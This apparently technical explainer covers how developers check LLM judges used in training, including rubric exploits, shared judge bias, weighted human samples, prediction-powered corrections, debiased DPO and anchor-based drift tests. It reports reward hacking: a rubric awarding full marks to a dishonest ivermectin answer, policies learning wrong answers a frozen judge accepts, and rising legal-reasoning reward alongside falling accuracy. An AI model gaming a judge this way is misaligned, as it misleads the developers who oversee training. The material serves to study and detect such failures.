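A rubric can also reward a false statement. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, and the evidence included no trials on preventing infection. One criterion in the generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

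On 150 such questions, 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on the model, scored a dishonest answer at least as high as the honest one. A strong model that could see the rubric wrote the dishonest answers, so these figures show how many rubrics a policy could exploit, not how many it would learn to exploit in training. On 45 of the hardest questions, rubrics based on a careful list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited, so it was possible to write a good rubric for these questions, at least against this attacker.

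### When the judges share a bias

The choice of reference judge can more than double the measured amount of hacking. Qin and colleagues took 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, kept the attacking answers and their scores the same, and changed only the model that decided whether each answer was dishonest. Claude Opus 5 found successful exploits in 33% of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76%. A developer should therefore keep one reference judge, with a fixed version and fixed instructions, throughout training, because gaps measured with different reference judges are not comparable.

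The other two models also flagged every answer that Claude had flagged. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three relied on the same lists of permitted and prohibited claims, and an error in a list can cause all three to make the same mistake. Qin and colleagues found omissions when they audited some of the material.

Judges can make the same errors even when they don't share a document. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues described earlier, three commercial judges chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. If one of these judges trained a policy and another checked it, their rates would differ by at most about 10 points, but both would be at least about 25 points higher than people's. The policy could become steadily more sycophantic while the gap between the two judges barely changed.

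Mahmoud and colleagues' panel shows indirect signs of the same problem. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. If each judge were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, the third would agree with a matching pair only about 83% of the time. The panel's actual accuracy is uncertain, but its members scored about 80 out of 100 against human experts' verdicts on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and failures. These figures suggest that three judges provide much less than three independent opinions. They do not measure the shared error, because the expert test used different answers and rubrics and experts also make mistakes.

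A reference judge shares fewer errors with the training judge if it comes from a different company and had no part in producing the training data. Using it for too many decisions can undo this benefit. If a developer tries many settings and keeps whichever one the reference judge scores highest, that judge's errors also influence the final policy. It helps to save another judge for a single comparison at the end.

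### What two judges can establish without human labels

By comparing the two judges' scores, a developer can learn without human labels that the policy has moved toward something the judges value differently, roughly when the shift began, and which criteria or answers account for it. If one judge's score rises while the other's falls, at least one of them is wrong about whether the answers are improving, but the scores don't show which.

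They can't reveal a bias that grows equally in both judges' scores. Write the scores as

training judge = quality + b₁

reference judge = quality + b₂

If quality falls by any amount *s* and the judges' biases, b₁ and b₂, both rise by *s*, neither score changes. The same score curves could therefore come from answers that are improving or from answers that are getting worse while both judges increasingly overrate them. Scoring more answers does not help, and neither does adding a third judge, because its bias is also unknown and could rise by *s* too.

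Settling the matter requires information about answer quality that doesn't come from either judge. Wang's experiment used an answer key. Without one, people have to assess the answers. Having them review only the answers on which the judges disagree would save effort but miss every answer that both judges overrate.

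## Keeping a sample of human judgments for comparison

Two judges can overrate the same answers, so people have to read some of the answers on which the judges agree. A *fresh human sample* is a random sample of the newest policy's outputs, which people label before the next round begins. (Thumbs-up ratings from users are no substitute, because users may reward flattery.)

The sample has to be fresh because a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it is judging. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for an extreme case, in which a judge grades several yes/no classifiers against its own answers. Each classifier is right wherever the judge is right, and on some other items too. The judge marks a classifier down for every item that the classifier gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the best classifier gets the lowest score. Few judges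 of essays or advice will fail so completely, but a judge that ranked the first policy's answers well may still rank a much better policy's answers badly.

### Drawing the sample

The developer draws a random sample of the pairs the judge has just labelled. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, says the selection must be random because the statistical corrections described below depend on it. Labels for the first 400 prompts in a file, or for answers that somebody complained about, can't represent the whole round.

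A random sample contains many easy pairs, so it helps to sample more where errors are more likely, such as pairs on which the training judge and the reference judge disagree, and prompts unlike those in earlier rounds. The developer then has to weight the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. Each label's weight is the number of pairs in its group divided by the number of those pairs that people labelled.

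Suppose the two judges disagree on 1,000 of a round's 10,000 pairs, and people label 200 pairs from each group:

| Group | Pairs | Labelled | Training judge wrong, according to people | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| Judges agree | 9,000 | 200 | 20 | 45 |

The estimated number of errors is 100 × 5 + 20 × 45 = 1,400, or 14% of the pairs. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 120 out of 400, or 30%. Of the 1,400 errors, 900 are in pairs where the judges agree, so a team that reviewed only disagreements would miss most of them.

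With the extra draws, the sample contains 120 errors to study, compared with about 56 in a simple random sample of 400. But the estimate of the overall error rate is slightly less precise, with a 95% interval of ±3.8 points instead of ±3.4, because each label in the larger group represents 45 pairs. A developer who mainly wants the overall rate should take few extra draws. Keeping each group's share of the labels fixed from round to round makes the rounds easier to compare.

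### Labelling it

Raters should not see the judge's verdict or know which policy wrote an answer, and they should see the two answers in random order. A rater who knows the verdict may lean toward it, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Using several raters per item reduces random mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The number of raters also affects measured agreement with the judge. A judge that is right 85% of the time, with errors independent of the raters', would agree with a single rater on 71% of pairs and with the majority of three on 78%. A team that moved from three raters to one between rounds would see agreement fall by seven points even if neither the judge nor the policy had changed.

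For a fixed number of ratings, having one person rate each item usually gives a more precise win rate than having three people rate each of fewer items. But one rating per item isn't enough to measure how often people disagree, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether 78% agreement between the judge and human raters is poor or about as good as anyone could achieve. One compromise is to have several people rate a random part of the sample.

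The developer also has to keep the sample separate from any work on the judge. Arawjo warns that even reading the disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts as tuning on those items. The judge will then make fewer errors on them than on the rest of the round, so the sample will understate the judge's bias. Once a round's comparison is finished, the developer can safely use its labels to improve the judge, as long as nobody uses them to measure the judge again.

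### Three hundred explanations a week at Netflix

Netflix provides a working example of regular human checks. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short messages linking a recommended title to one the viewer has already watched. It produced hundreds of thousands of distinct messages a week, far too many for people to read. Three automated judges each check one requirement. If a message fails, the system sends it back to the generator with the judge's reason, up to three times, and drops it if it still fails.

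Each week the team draws about 300 messages for people to label. The sample includes fixed proportions of messages that passed without revision, messages that passed after revision and messages that the system dropped. The team also oversamples newly added titles, where it expects the judge to have the most trouble. Sampling revised messages separately is a good precaution, because the generator has rewritten them to satisfy the judge.

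At least three people rate each message, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The team then scores the judge and each rater against that majority. One measure is the share of bad messages that the judge rejects, another is the share of good messages that it passes, and a third also takes account of whether it rejects bad messages for the right reason. On every measure the judge has to satisfy

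judge's score ≥ average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

If three raters match the majority on 96%, 93% and 90% of messages, the average is 93% and the standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge must match the majority on at least 87%, two standard deviations below the average. The team prefers this to a fixed pass mark because people disagree more in a week of difficult messages, and the judge should not fail just because the messages were difficult.

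The rule's weakness is that careless rating also lowers the pass mark. If the third rater gets tired and matches the majority only 80% of the time, the judge's pass mark falls from 87% to about 73%. A standard deviation computed from three people is also very imprecise. A developer who adopts the rule could add a fixed minimum that the judge must meet however much the raters disagree.

The judge stayed above the pass mark on every measure throughout the five-week test, including on new titles. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample may have been too small to detect a moderate decline. If 60 of the 300 messages were bad and the judge rejected 80% of them, the 95% interval for that rejection rate would be ±10 points. No alert occurred, so the automatic retuning that should follow one has been tested only offline.

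The people reading the messages also noticed problems that the agreement scores did not reflect. Some comparisons of stand-up specials were based on surface features despite very different cultural settings, and some messages met every requirement but were still confusing. The judges' rubrics were developed from the raters' guidelines, so a gap in the guidelines could affect both raters and judges without lowering their agreement. When a problem recurred, experts revised the guidelines and retuned the judges. Raters in a training pipeline should likewise have a place to report anything the rubric does not cover.

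Netflix monitored a deployed judge and did not train the generator on its scores, a use that Kong and colleagues mention only as future work. The five quiet weeks are therefore weak evidence of how long a judge would stay reliable if a generator were trained on its scores. The sampling and rating procedures transfer more easily to training, although people would have to finish labeling before the next round starts.

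### How many labels a round needs

The number of labels depends on the smallest change that the developer wants to detect. Suppose the judge agreed with people on a share p₁ of pairs in one round, and the developer wants to notice if agreement falls to p₂ in a later one. Each of the two rounds then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled items. The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 5%, which means that the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real fall from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five.

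For a fall from 80% to 70%,

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 labeled items per round, nearly four times the 290 needed to detect a fall twice as large. With three raters per item, 290 items need 870 ratings, or about 44 hours of work at three minutes each. A team that labels 100 items a round can reliably detect a fall from 80% only if agreement drops to about 62% or lower.

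If the developer knows the starting agreement precisely, perhaps from a large initial study, only the new round adds uncertainty. The developer can then detect the fall to 70% with about 140 labels, and the fall to 75% with about 530. Pooling rounds also helps, since comparing three rounds of 300 items each with the previous three can reveal a fall of about 5.5 points. However, the warning comes later, after the policy has trained on more of the bad labels.

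Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system being compared, and the accompanying software does not compute corrected statistics with fewer than 15. These are the minimums for the statistical methods to work properly. With 30 labels, an agreement rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about ±14 points, so a team collecting 30 labels a round would miss most drift.

The formula applies to one planned comparison, so testing after every round raises the chance of a false alarm. A fall in agreement doesn't show whether the judge or the policy's answers changed, so developers also keep an anchor set, which is a fixed set of old outputs with stored human labels.

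Agreement can also stay the same while a bias grows. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 12% of comparisons between the new policy and a baseline. If the judge wrongly favours the policy in 6% of comparisons and the baseline in another 6%, the errors cancel out and the policy's win rate is right. If the split is 10% and 2%, the judge overstates the win rate by 8 points, although agreement is still 88%. Dorner and colleagues show that with an agreement rate of *r*, the bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction, provided the true win rate isn't too close to 0 or 100%. The developer should therefore record the direction of every disagreement.

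### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

The human labels can also correct the judge's win rate. Suppose the judge compares the new policy with a baseline on 10,000 pairs, and the policy wins 70% of them. On a further 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, both the judge and people give verdicts. People prefer the policy in 62% of these. A developer could discard the judge's verdicts and report 62%, with a 95% interval of ±4.8 points. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both sets of labels:

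corrected rate = judge's rate on the 10,000 + (people's rate on the 400 − judge's rate on the 400)

If the judge's rate on the 400 pairs is also 70%, the corrected rate is 70 + (62 − 70) = 62%. If it is 72%, the corrected rate is 70 + (62 − 72) = 60%. In that case, the 400 pairs happened to suit the policy slightly better than the 10,000 did, and the developer can use the large set of judge labels to correct for the difference.

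The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever its cause, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the judge favours length, flattery or something nobody has thought of. How much precision it adds depends on how often the judge and people disagree. For yes/no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance in a form equivalent to

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (d − e²)/n

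where p is the judge's rate (0.70) and N is the size of the large set (10,000). The second part is the squared standard error from the 500-pair example, here with a bias e of 0.08 and n = 400 human-labelled pairs; d is again the share of disagreements. The first part is tiny because the judge's labels are plentiful, so only more human labels or a better judge can make the estimate much more precise.

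| | 12% disagreement | 24% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| People only | ±4.8 points | ±4.8 points |
| Plain correction | ±3.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| Human labels that would give the same precision as the plain correction | about 770 | about 390 |
| Tuned correction | ±3.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Human labels that would give the same precision as the tuned correction | about 860 | about 510 |

When the judge disagrees with the human labels 12% of the time, the plain correction makes an estimate from the 400 labels as precise as one from nearly twice as many labels without the judge. At 24% disagreement, the corrected estimate is very slightly worse than one from the 400 human labels alone.

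The tuned version comes from *PPI++* (2023). It multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, where λ = 0 ignores the judge and λ = 1 gives the plain correction. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone. In this example, the best λ is about 0.76 at 12% disagreement and 0.49 at 24%. In practice, the developer must estimate λ from the same human labels. Arawjo adds an adjustment to keep the estimate stable when there are few labels.

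The precision of the tuned version depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's:

effective number of human labels = n / [ 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N) ]

In the example, ρ² is about 0.56 at 12% disagreement and 0.23 at 24%. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the human labels as useful as about one and a half times as many labels without the judge. Arawjo suggests not using the judge at all if ρ² is below 0.2.

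This can save only a limited share of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge giving yes/no scores is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased correction can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of human labels would, however many judge labels there are. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit may well apply to self-rewarding pipelines, because the policy judges itself.

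The large and small sets also have to measure the same thing. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulates the method because people rate individual documents, but the goal is to measure the quality of the search results for a whole query. A rubric pipeline has a similar problem if people check single criteria and the developer wants to correct the score for the whole answer.

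### Why a good judge still needs correcting

Arawjo's simulations suggest that the correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. With numerical scores, uncorrected tests gave the most false findings when agreement was high. A likely reason is that a very consistent judge produces little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. Yes/no labels were safer, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) still led to false findings about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

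In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses synthetic data, a student is building an app that gives users feedback after they practice job interviews. The student adds rules for plainer writing, which also make the feedback shorter, and has a judge score 60 outputs from each version on a 25-point scale. The plain version is better by 1.5 points, but the judge's preference for longer feedback almost exactly cancels this gain. The judge's scores show a difference of −0.08 points, so the new rules appear to have had no effect. The student then labels 15 outputs from each version without knowing which version each came from. These labels agree closely with the judge's scores, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using the labels to correct the judge's scores gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

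With a large enough human sample, the same correction would also show when a win rate has risen only because the answers have grown longer.

### Carrying the correction into training

A corrected win rate tells the developer how the policy is doing, but the policy still trains on the judge's uncorrected labels. Xia and colleagues developed two methods that apply a similar correction during training. *Debiased DPO* changes the loss to

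corrected loss = average loss with the judge's labels − weighted average of [ loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label ]

The second average covers only the pairs that people have labelled. When people and the judge agree on a pair, the bracket is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the correction. When the judge prefers a padded answer and people prefer the concise one, the correction subtracts the loss for the judge's choice and adds the loss for the human choice.

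The weights are needed when the human-labelled and judge-labelled answers came from different policies. Each pair's weight is its probability under the policy that wrote the judge-labelled data, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the human-labelled data. These ratios can become extreme. If each token of a 500-token answer is 1% more likely under the newer policy, the whole answer is about 145 times as likely. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of answers that are missing from the human-labelled data. If both sets come from the current policy, every weight is 1, which is another reason to collect a new human sample each round.

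In theory, a judge that agrees with people more often also reduces the number of human labels needed. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the part due to having few human labels grows with √(ν/n), where ν is how often the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of human labels.

To test debiased DPO, the researchers started from labelled preference pairs and treated the labels as correct. For summaries and dialogue, the labels came from people in existing datasets. For film reviews, the researchers generated new pairs, and GPT-4o-mini stood in for people. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, and restored the correct labels on a random 20% of pairs. They compared it with ordinary DPO on the same mixture and with DPO on entirely correct labels. These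 are the win rates at the lower of the temperatures they tested (only one is given for film reviews):

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

These results are weak evidence about judge bias because random flips don't favour long answers, flattery or any other feature, and the better answer is still preferred more often than not. In a more realistic test, a small Qwen model played the AI judge and a larger one stood in for people, and the two agreed on 62% of pairs. Debiased DPO raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%, compared with 83.7% when the larger model supplied all the labels. But the larger model also scored the final answers, so the test shows only that the method moved the policy toward that model's preferences.

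The main comparisons also omit DPO trained only on the human-labelled fifth of the data. When both verdicts are equally common, labels that are right 60% of the time have a squared correlation (ρ²) of only 0.04 with correct labels. By Arawjo's formula, adding such labels would improve a win-rate estimate about as much as having 3% more human labels. Training is a different task, but debiased DPO may have done well mainly because it gave the correct labels more influence, with the judge's labels contributing little.

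The second method, *Debiased IPO*, gave similar results. It generates new answers during training and repeatedly re-estimates how often people would prefer the current policy to the reference model. On summaries at the lower temperature, it raised the win rate from 66.2% for the uncorrected method to 71.7%. Giving the "human" labels extra weight raised it to 77.6%, while training on correct labels reached 85.3%. A language model supplied the "human" labels in these experiments too. None of the experiments ran several rounds with a persistently biased judge, so it is still unknown whether these corrections would stop silent drift.

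### When the human labels are wrong

Human raters are biased and inconsistent too. As with automated judges, averaging more labels reduces the inconsistency but not a bias that most raters share. If raters disagree widely even with clear instructions, the question may be too vague. Arawjo recommends combining people and automated judges only when people would agree substantially with one another.

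A shared bias is also hard to recognize. In the SummEval data described earlier, raters may have scored longer summaries higher for their extra content or just for their length. Xu and colleagues conclude that removing a judge's preference for a feature improves its ranking only when the standard of comparison doesn't share that preference. If raters reward padding as much as the judge does, a human sample won't reveal the policy's padding. An answer key is better where one exists, and for factual or medical answers it helps to use experts who have time to check sources.

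Human raters can provide a useful check even if they are biased. Training pushes the policy toward the judge's errors, but not toward the errors of people whose labels never enter training. The judge and the raters will share some errors, especially if the judge originally learned from human choices. But if the policy finds an odd phrase that only the judge rewards, using that phrase won't raise its scores from human raters.

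This argument fails if the raters are passing on a model's verdicts. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media investigated contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Two of three such contractors interviewed said that people had lost this work for using AI. One of the contractors admitted to using it and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which employs some of the raters, told 404 Media that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

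The interviews were anonymous and don't give a reliable rate of AI use, but they show that some raters use AI even when their contracts forbid it. Employers may also catch only a small or unusual share of the raters who do this. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. When a rater copies a model's choice between two answers, there is no text to examine, so reviewers can check only the speed of the work.

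Different kinds of bad rating have opposite effects on the comparison. Return to the 400 pairs on which people prefer the policy 62% of the time, the judge prefers it 70% of the time, and the two disagree on 12%:

- If a quarter of the labels are copies of the judge's verdicts, the human rate appears to be 64% and disagreement falls to 9%. The corrected win rate is then two points too high, and its interval shrinks from ±3.4 to ±3.0.
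- If a tenth of the labels are random, agreement falls from 88% to about 84%.
- If a tenth are deliberately wrong, agreement falls to about 80%, which looks like a judge that has become worse.

Copying is the most dangerous of these because it makes the judge look better and the estimate look more precise. A rater who uses a different model from the training judge raises agreement less, but still brings in any bias the two models share.

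Majority voting only partly protects the sample from a rater who copies the judge. If the other two raters are honest, are each right 80% of the time, and err independently, they disagree on 32% of pairs, and the copier's vote decides all of those.

AI detectors are unlikely to solve the problem. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use them because they are unreliable, and to look instead at the overall pattern of a rater's work. A more direct test is to mix in pairs on which a small, supervised group of people has unanimously rejected the judge's choice. Honest raters should usually reject it too, while someone copying the judge or a model with the same bias will keep choosing it. The developer can also repeat some pairs with the answers in the opposite order to expose raters who choose at random. If the supervised group also labels a random part of every round's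 sample, the developer can estimate the other raters' error by comparing the two sets of labels.

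## Telling a changed judge from a changed model

When a judge's scores change, or it agrees with people less often, the cause can be the policy or the judge itself. If the developer uses the judge through a company's API, the company can update the model behind the judge without notice.

A new version of a judge model can change scores substantially. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive versions of commercial models review the same conference submissions. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 (183 papers) and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to a Gemini 4 model (60 papers). Repeating the reviews with the same version changed the verdict on only one to five of about two dozen papers. In a separate test, Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, and their acceptance rates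 still differed by 79 points. In a training pipeline, a drop of that size would look as if the policy had suddenly failed.

### Scoring old answers again

The current judge periodically rescores the anchor set, a fixed set of old answers and their human labels. Because the set never changes, changes to the policy cannot affect the scores. If the scores move by more than the judge's usual random variation, the judge has changed. The judge here includes its instructions, its settings and the code that reads its verdicts, because a change to any of them can also move the scores.

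The developer should draw the anchors from the same kind of task as the training prompts and keep them out of all training. A judge that has trained on the anchors may have learned their labels.

Comparing the judge's new scores with its old ones is enough to detect a change. The human labels show whether the judge now agrees with people more or less than before. The labels matter most in self-rewarding training, where the judge is meant to change every round.

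A developer who decides when to replace the judge can compare the two versions once, before switching, by scoring the anchors with both. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined five version changes among models that graded the same 977 Portuguese essays. Each change moved the average score by between 19 and 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Comparing the two versions on 20 essays would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays. Small sets work because both versions score the same essays, so differences in quality between essays cancel out.

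### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An API judge can change at any time, so the developer has to keep checking. A common approach is to take the most recent anchor scores, test whether their average differs from the original average, and repeat the test whenever a new score arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and the developer acts on the first alarm. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

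1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

after only 14 tests. Consecutive tests share most of their data, so the real figure rises more slowly, but it keeps rising for as long as the monitoring continues.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, with one anchor scored after every five answers. A rolling test of this kind raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. When the judge changed partway through, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change.

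### Betting against "nothing has changed"

The alternative is to treat each anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the wealth should not grow on average, so a large wealth is evidence of a change. According to *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026), the idea builds on work by the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies it to changes in a language model's behaviour.

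Li's version for judges first puts each comparison with the human label on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so g is 0.5 when they match. Before monitoring starts, the original judge scores the whole anchor set, and the average of g becomes the baseline, q. After that, the program draws an anchor at random, has the current judge score it and multiplies the wealth by

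1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. This bet pays off when the judge becomes harsher. A second bet, with g − q in place of q − g, pays off when the judge becomes more lenient.

Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is 1. An anchor with g = 0.45 multiplies the first bettor's wealth by 1.05, and one with g = 0.55 multiplies it by 0.95. With an unchanged judge, g averages q, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The program can adjust λ based on earlier anchors, but it must set λ before the next score is available and keep it small enough that the wealth can't go below zero.

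These rules limit false alarms however often anyone checks. If the judge hasn't changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches a threshold c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). Otherwise, a bettor who planned to stop at c would have an average final wealth above 1, which is impossible with fair bets.

Suppose a rubric has five items and the developer tests each in both directions, which makes ten bets. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each bet can have a 0.5% chance, so the threshold is 1/0.005 = 200. If a change in the judge makes one bettor's wealth grow by 5% per anchor, the alarm comes after

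n = log(200) / log(1.05) ≈ 109 anchors

With one anchor for every five new answers, the judge will have scored about 545 new answers by then.

With a well-chosen λ, 5% growth corresponds to a shift of about a third of the standard deviation of g across the anchors. For small shifts, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes nearly four times as many anchors. A developer should therefore choose the number of anchors based on the smallest change that would matter.

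The guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. Li ran the monitor on stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary a little between gradings, so a baseline from a single pass is slightly wrong. Even a small error can build up into a false alarm over months of monitoring. Averaging several gradings of each anchor at the start reduces this error.

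### Deciding what to blame

Li's paper, a single-author preprint from June 2026, is about monitoring deployed products. It combines the anchor test with a main test that watches for falling scores on new answers. In the main test a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a random 30% to correct it. The anchors track the stronger judge. The system then reaches one of three verdicts:

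- **No change**, if neither test raises an alarm.
- **The judge changed**, if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main test or within a set number of answers after it.
- **The product changed**, if the main test raises an alarm and the anchor test does not do so within that number of answers.

The set number of answers is called the *guard window*. The rule is weighted towards blaming the judge because a changed judge also distorts scores on new answers, which makes the main alarm unreliable.

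Li tested the rule on assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and repeated the experiment on summaries without adjusting any settings. Li used 200 anchors and set a 10% false-alarm limit for each test. The change came after 300 of the 1,200 answers.

| What changed | Correct verdicts, assistant answers | Correct verdicts, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
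| Stricter judge prompt, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse answers, same judge | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

(The abstract gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on summaries, but the results table has only 120 runs.)

The new version of the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. It raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on the assistant answers the alarm came a median of 498 answers after the change. With only 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 answers, the test detected this change in 4 of 60 runs on both datasets. Li's rule never misclassified the new version as a change in the product, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the main test detects only falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

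The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule because it lowered most scores and could set off the main alarm. In 120 runs on assistant answers, the rule wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product 29 times with a guard window of 50 answers and 10 times with a window of 300. With the wider window, the rule takes longer to attribute a drop to the product, but it detects no fewer real drops in quality.

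Half of those 120 runs also contained a real fall in quality, and Li counts "the judge changed" as the correct verdict for them. So the verdict means the developer can't trust the main scores until they resolve the problem with the judge. The product, or the policy in a training pipeline, may also have gotten worse.

A sensitive main test needs an anchor test that detects judge changes just as quickly. A related experiment used a larger, artificial change to the judge. With 50 anchors scored at the slower rate, the main test raised its alarm first, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors scored at the faster rate, the rule made this error in none of the runs.

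The featured set-up cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer, or 68–71% with the 300-answer guard window. A version that cost 21% as much missed most real drops in quality. These figures leave out the cost of labelling the anchors. In a training pipeline, the judge already scores everything, so re-scoring anchors adds little grading. For example, 200 anchors add 0.5% to a round of 40,000 gradings.

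Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting a change in an average, and set its threshold using 60 unchanged streams. It kept false alarms low but detected the new judge version in only 8% of runs on assistant answers and 40% on summaries. The rolling test again did badly on the summaries, raising false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams.

### Changes that an average can hide

The average score can show that a judge has changed, but not how much damage the change will do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) separates three kinds of change. A judge may score everything higher or lower, rank the answers differently, or stop distinguishing between them.

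A uniform shift in the judge's scores matters if the pipeline keeps only answers above a pass mark, but not for DPO, which uses only the order of the two answers in a pair. A change in that order alters the preference labels even if the average score stays the same. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, a pipeline that discards tied pairs will lose most of its data.

Zhang and Yang found signs of all three when they compared successive versions of open models on machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction to the scores could remove the difference. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 86% of pairs were tied.

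The Mistral judge still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer reading the explanations could easily have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The collapse did not occur on code reviews, so anchors from another task would not have revealed it.

Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 anchor gradings before a new judge goes into use. The new judge isn't usable if more than half its scores have the same value, or if it barely separates good anchors from flawed ones. The developer then checks whether the old and new judges' rankings of the anchors differ more than the rankings from two runs of either judge. If they do, the developer should keep the old judge or score everything again. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, a correction based on the anchors may be enough. Zhang and Yang chose their cut-offs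 after seeing most of their data, so the numbers are provisional.

Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of how much a judge has changed. Gemma 4 was harsher by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.11 on a wider set of proposals. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. The anchor test reliably shows that these judges changed, but a developer who wants to correct current scores should measure the change on current answers.

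### A fixed judge can fail on a new policy's answers

The most important limit of anchors for training is that their scores don't change when a new policy exploits a fixed judge's blind spots. In Wang's mathematics experiment, the policy learned to write wrong answers that a frozen judge accepted. An anchor set would have shown no change throughout training, because it would have contained none of those answers.

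*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to reward models scoring answers increasingly unlike those they were trained on. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case in legal reasoning, where the training reward rose while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also became longer and used more citations and legal jargon.

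A judge doesn't always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) took a judge trained to give accurate probabilities and tested it on 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. The average reward the judge gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, but the researchers could establish that only by checking new answers against an answer key.

Li's experiments do not cover this failure. Nobody trained the product on the judge's scores, and the worse answers in the simulation were ones the strong judge had already scored low. In silent drift under a fixed judge, the main test would show no drop, the anchors would not move, and the verdict would be "no change".

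### Reading anchors and fresh samples together

The developer therefore needs both the anchor set and a fresh human-labelled sample from each round, collected as described in the previous section. The anchors show whether the judge has changed, and the fresh sample shows whether its judgments of the policy's current outputs are still accurate.

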